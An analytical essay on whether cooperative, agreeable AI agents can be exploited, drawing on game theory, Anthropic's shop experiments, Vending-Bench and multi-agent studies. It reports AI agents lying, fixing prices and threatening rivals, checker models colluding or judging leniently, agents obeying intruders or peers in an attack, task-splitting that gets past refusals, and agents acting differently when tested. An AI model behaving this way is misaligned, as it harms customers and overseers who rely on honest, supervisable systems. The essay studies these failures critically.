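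Copies of the same model may have another reason to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an agent could reason that its opponent is so similar that both will probably make the same choice, in which case cooperating would bring a better result than defecting. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Similarity can also lead agents to defect together, so a disposition shared by thousands of copies could either prevent or cause a great deal of conflict. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

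There is some evidence that good default behaviour reduces harm. The Claude town in Emergence World had no crimes, although its prompts encouraged confrontation. Anthropic's model announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports record scores for traits such as acting in the user's interest, along with much less deception and cooperation with misuse than in its predecessor, Opus 4.7. These are the developer's own measurements, and two improvements in one model don't show that one caused the other. But the results suggest that a developer can make a model kinder to its users without making it easier to misuse.

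### Giving too much away

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much an agent can lose by cooperating unconditionally. The table gives the total score of the strategy in each row over ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Strategy | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

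An unconditional cooperator scores 0 against a constant defector, which scores 50. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round and then defects too, so it scores 9 against the defector's 14. The defector would have scored more, 30, by cooperating with tit-for-tat. In a large population that contains only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, the tit-for-tat players score more on average as long as they make up more than one in seventeen of the population.

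Unconditional cooperators can also put other agents at risk, because they never retaliate and so rely on others to keep defectors away. Among tit-for-tat players, they score as well as everyone else, so nothing stops their numbers from growing. But once they exceed about 44% of the population, a newcomer that always defects averages over 30 points and outscores all the others.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agreeable agent behaved in a real business. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Employees talked it into offering discount codes and lower prices, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount, given that nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed just as readily. It called this an excellent point and announced an end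 to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the agent too willing to grant requests. That can't explain all of its mistakes. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, though accepting would have pleased the customer, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't researched their cost.

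One reply to the exploitation objection is that better procedures can protect an agreeable agent. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers newer Claude models with better tools. Requiring the shop agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most effective changes, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. However, employees who set out to trick the agent could still exploit its eagerness to please. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that when Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar shop, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5 and several bottles of wine.

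Another reply is to train agents to resist exploitation, but this may weaken some of their good behaviour. Andon Labs, which helped run the shop, also makes Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a vending machine business. In a competitive version, earlier Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, says that Anthropic blamed this behaviour on training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

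Anderson writes that the bad behaviours then disappeared, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. A commentary on the developer's test results, also called *Claude Opus 4.8*, found that the model had become somewhat worse at handling adversarial situations, probably because of the missing training.

The evidence for a direct trade-off between being hard to cheat and being honest is weaker than it looks. Anthropic removed two kinds of training together, so the business training may have caused most of the dishonesty. Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, but this is poor evidence that honesty costs money, because Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8's long reasoning used up its working memory.

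### Agents that refuse to trade with free-riders

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) tested whether generous agents survive competition better if they avoid selfish ones. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna managed 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops. A farm could make beer only by trading with a farm of the other kind. Each agent then decided how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

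In every round, 40 farms closed and new ones took their place. The more beer a farm had kept and invested in expansion, the more likely it was to acquire a new farm and pass on its constitution, a short list of written principles. Agents also revised their constitutions after each round, and the model sometimes replaced a principle with an entirely new one.

All the farms in a simulation started with the same constitution, and every version asked agents to send half their beer to humans, at least in normal circumstances. The versions differed in their rules for trade:

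- Altruists had no rule about trading partners.
- Altruistic enforcers rejected partners who did not commit to sending humans at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers also rejected partners who were not selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers had the same rules but relaxed them when the average share sent to humans fell below 40%. They also sent only 30% of their own beer to humans if their partner had made no commitment to share.

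The table gives average totals over ten simulations of 100 rounds each.

| Starting constitution | Successful trades | Beer produced | Beer sent to humans | Share sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcer | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 77% | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

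The altruistic agents cooperated best with each other and produced the most beer, but humans received the least. As constitutions changed, the altruists continued to trade with farms that kept more beer for themselves, and those farms grew faster. Agents can therefore cooperate well with each other and still serve people poorly.

Strict enforcement kept the agents generous for longer, but so many trades failed that humans received hardly more beer from norm enforcers than from ordinary enforcers. It also backfires when too many farms are selfish. Suppose norm enforcers trade only with each other and give away half their beer, while selfish farms keep all of theirs but can trade only among themselves. If a third of the farms are selfish, a selfish farm finds a partner a third of the time and invests all its beer. An enforcer finds a partner two-thirds of the time and invests half its beer,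 so both grow equally fast. If more than a third are selfish, the enforcers grow more slowly than the selfish farms.

The pragmatic agents sent humans about 25% more beer than the norm enforcers did, though with only ten runs each the difference was borderline statistically significant. They also became less generous over time, so pragmatic enforcement slowed the drift towards selfishness but didn't stop it. Chassang's agents could also read a partner's principles before deciding whether to trade, an advantage that real agents usually lack.

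### Cooperation at other people's expense

Some markets work only because sellers don't cooperate. Anthropic had three to eight Claude agents sell the same product and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list.

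Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition would also lead sellers with identical costs to the same price. How far the price stays above cost matters more. The private messages are much clearer evidence. In one, an agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

In another simulation, three buyers and three sellers took part in auctions over eight rounds. The prompts explained how to send messages but told agents that they could stay silent. According to *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, every model tested formed cartels anyway.

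Making AI agents less agreeable would not necessarily stop them from fixing prices, because selfish sellers also have good reason to do so. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28%. These algorithms were far simpler than language models and had not been trained to be polite. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) also cites experiments in which a basic trial-and-error learning method produced collusion in auctions.

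Agreeableness could make an agent more likely to accept another agent's proposal to fix prices. In a Vending-Bench contest quoted by Reece (2026), three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 agreed. The deal was bad for customers, and the two agents that accepted it lost out when Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

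The agents weren't simply too trusting, since they also broke agreements. Vending Times (2026) reports 11 broken agreements by Claude, two by Sol and one by Kimi. Sol's betrayal was dishonest, but it also lowered the price, though only by a cent. Keeping promises to other agents is therefore not always good for the public.

A defender of agreeable agents can reply that a properly cooperative agent would consider the customers and refuse to join the cartel. That is a reasonable goal for training, but the agent would have to recognise that customers pay higher prices because of the agreement, and its politeness to other sellers doesn't show that it does.

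Collusion could also weaken safety measures. Developers increasingly use one model to check another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that many such arrangements fail if the two models cooperate. The models may judge each other leniently, or help each other hide information from the people or systems meant to supervise them.

The shop's second phase included a mild example of a lenient checker. Anthropic gave the shop agent an AI manager called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

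Some of those requests may have been justified, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that Cash was too lenient. But Anthropic concluded that the manager helped little and shared many of the shop agent's weaknesses, since both ran on the same model. Anderson recommends checking a model with a different one, ideally from another family. That makes shared blind spots less likely, but it wouldn't help if both models tend to give in to polite requests.

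### Obeying the wrong person

An agent that readily helps its owner can also end up helping an intruder. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that could use email, access files and run commands on a computer. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners. The paper documents eleven cases of failure and doesn't measure how often failures occur, but it shows that the problem occurs outside simple conversations.

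An unsupported claim of authority can be enough to mislead an agreeable agent. When Anthropic's staff were choosing a name for the shop's AI manager, one employee told the shop agent that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and the agent accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's organisers had to step in.

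An agent can also help with something harmful because nobody shows it the whole plan. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate agents. If an agent can't see the harm in its own task, it has no reason to refuse, so neither a kind disposition nor training to refuse obviously dangerous requests offers much protection.

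Agents may defer to each other as well as to people. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. In its reasoning, one agent cited its peers' participation, much like the agents that follow a majority in opinion experiments. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to others.

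The incident is unrepresentative of normal behaviour because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents that found the others' message board were also probably already looking for ways to cheat. Chassang quotes another agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and decided not to take part, so not every agent deferred. But there is no public evidence that any agent tried to stop or report the attack.

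The reply to the compliance objection is that an agent can be kind without being obedient. The shop agent that gave in easily on prices, and even gave away a tungsten cube, still refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. A business could also limit what the agent can do. For example, if the software requires an owner's approval for any large discount, an employee who persuades the agent to offer one still won't get it without that approval.

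### Tests that contain no attacker

Developers also use simulated people to test AI systems before release. If those people are too agreeable, the test can make a vulnerable system look safe. Suppose one in fifty real customers tries to cheat a sales agent, but only one in a thousand simulated customers does. Over 100 conversations, the agent has an 87% chance of meeting at least one cheat among real customers, but only about a 10% chance among simulated ones. A developer could easily see no fraud in the simulation and conclude that the agent resists it.

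The same problem affects simulations of emergencies. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) simulated people escaping from an earthquake to see whether competition for the exits would gradually turn into cooperation. They removed hints about cooperation from their prompts but could not remove the model's own tendencies. They also had no real evacuation to compare with the simulated one. If agents queue politely from the start, a planner could wrongly decide that a narrow exit is safe.

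Something similar can happen when the people in a test are real. The shop in Anthropic's office gave away less in its second phase partly because employees had grown tired of asking for deals, so the number of discounts alone would have overstated the agent's improvement. Anthropic responded by bringing in Wall Street Journal reporters, who were still keen to get things for free.

Developers can avoid false reassurance from cooperative simulations by adding an attacker themselves. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent received no warning that any might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar from the contradictions. As that rate increased, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near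 85%, a difference that would not have appeared if all the sources had been honest.

Scripted attackers can use only the tricks that somebody has thought of. Attackers played by language models are more flexible, but models tend to play scheming characters crudely. Human testers are therefore still useful, even though they cost more and eventually get bored.

Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Vending Times that it is unclear whether the models in the vending contest recognised it as an experiment. An agent that recognises a test may lie more freely than it would in a real shop because it treats the test as a game, or it may behave better because it expects someone to check. In either case, adding more simulated customers won't show how the agent treats real ones.

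### Cooperating on conditions

Conditional cooperation addresses much of the concern that cooperative agents can be exploited, because it lets an agent work well with others without giving everything away. In Chassang's farms, agents that refused to trade with free-riders supplied more beer to humans than agents that traded with everyone.

But tit-for-tat can turn one mistake into repeated retaliation. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the first defects by mistake in round three. The second copies that defection in round four, the first copies it in round five, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each ends with 26 points instead of the 30 it would have earned if both had always cooperated. If the second agent also defects by mistake in round five, both defect for the rest of the game and end with 17.

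Some forgiveness helps by shortening feuds. If two tit-for-tat agents each overlook a third of defections at random, a feud between them lasts for only two retaliations on average. Forgiveness makes an agent slightly easier to exploit. Against a constant defector, the forgiving agent can expect 6 points instead of 9, while the defector can expect 26, which is still less than the 30 it could earn by cooperating.

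Outside a simple game, an agent often can't tell whether it has been cheated. In Anthropic's programming experiment, retaliation made things worse. This continued until some of the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and explained themselves. Many successful truces included apologies, the removal of harmful code and a request for a human to step in. An agent that asks why its work has disappeared before retaliating will avoid many of these fights.

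Retaliation can also spread. Hammond and colleagues note that when one agent takes too much from a shared resource, others often respond by taking more, so it runs out faster. Each agent can then justify its behaviour by pointing to another's. The danger is greatest when a mistake is hard to undo, as in a war game where the response to a misread threat may be a nuclear strike.

Agents also need to cooperate with a partner who is right but outnumbered. In a separate Anthropic test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. Making agents more suspicious could protect them from liars,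 but it could also make them dismiss a colleague who has important information.

Even if agents could judge their partners perfectly, some good behaviour shouldn't depend on what others do. A shop agent can reasonably stop giving credit to a customer who never pays, but it shouldn't start lying to other customers because a rival shop does. Chassang's pragmatic agents sent less beer to humans when their trading partner had not committed to sharing, so humans suffered for another farm's selfishness. That may be acceptable if it keeps generous farms in business. But under the same rule, an AI agent deciding whether to join an attack would be allowed to do so once enough of its peers had joined.
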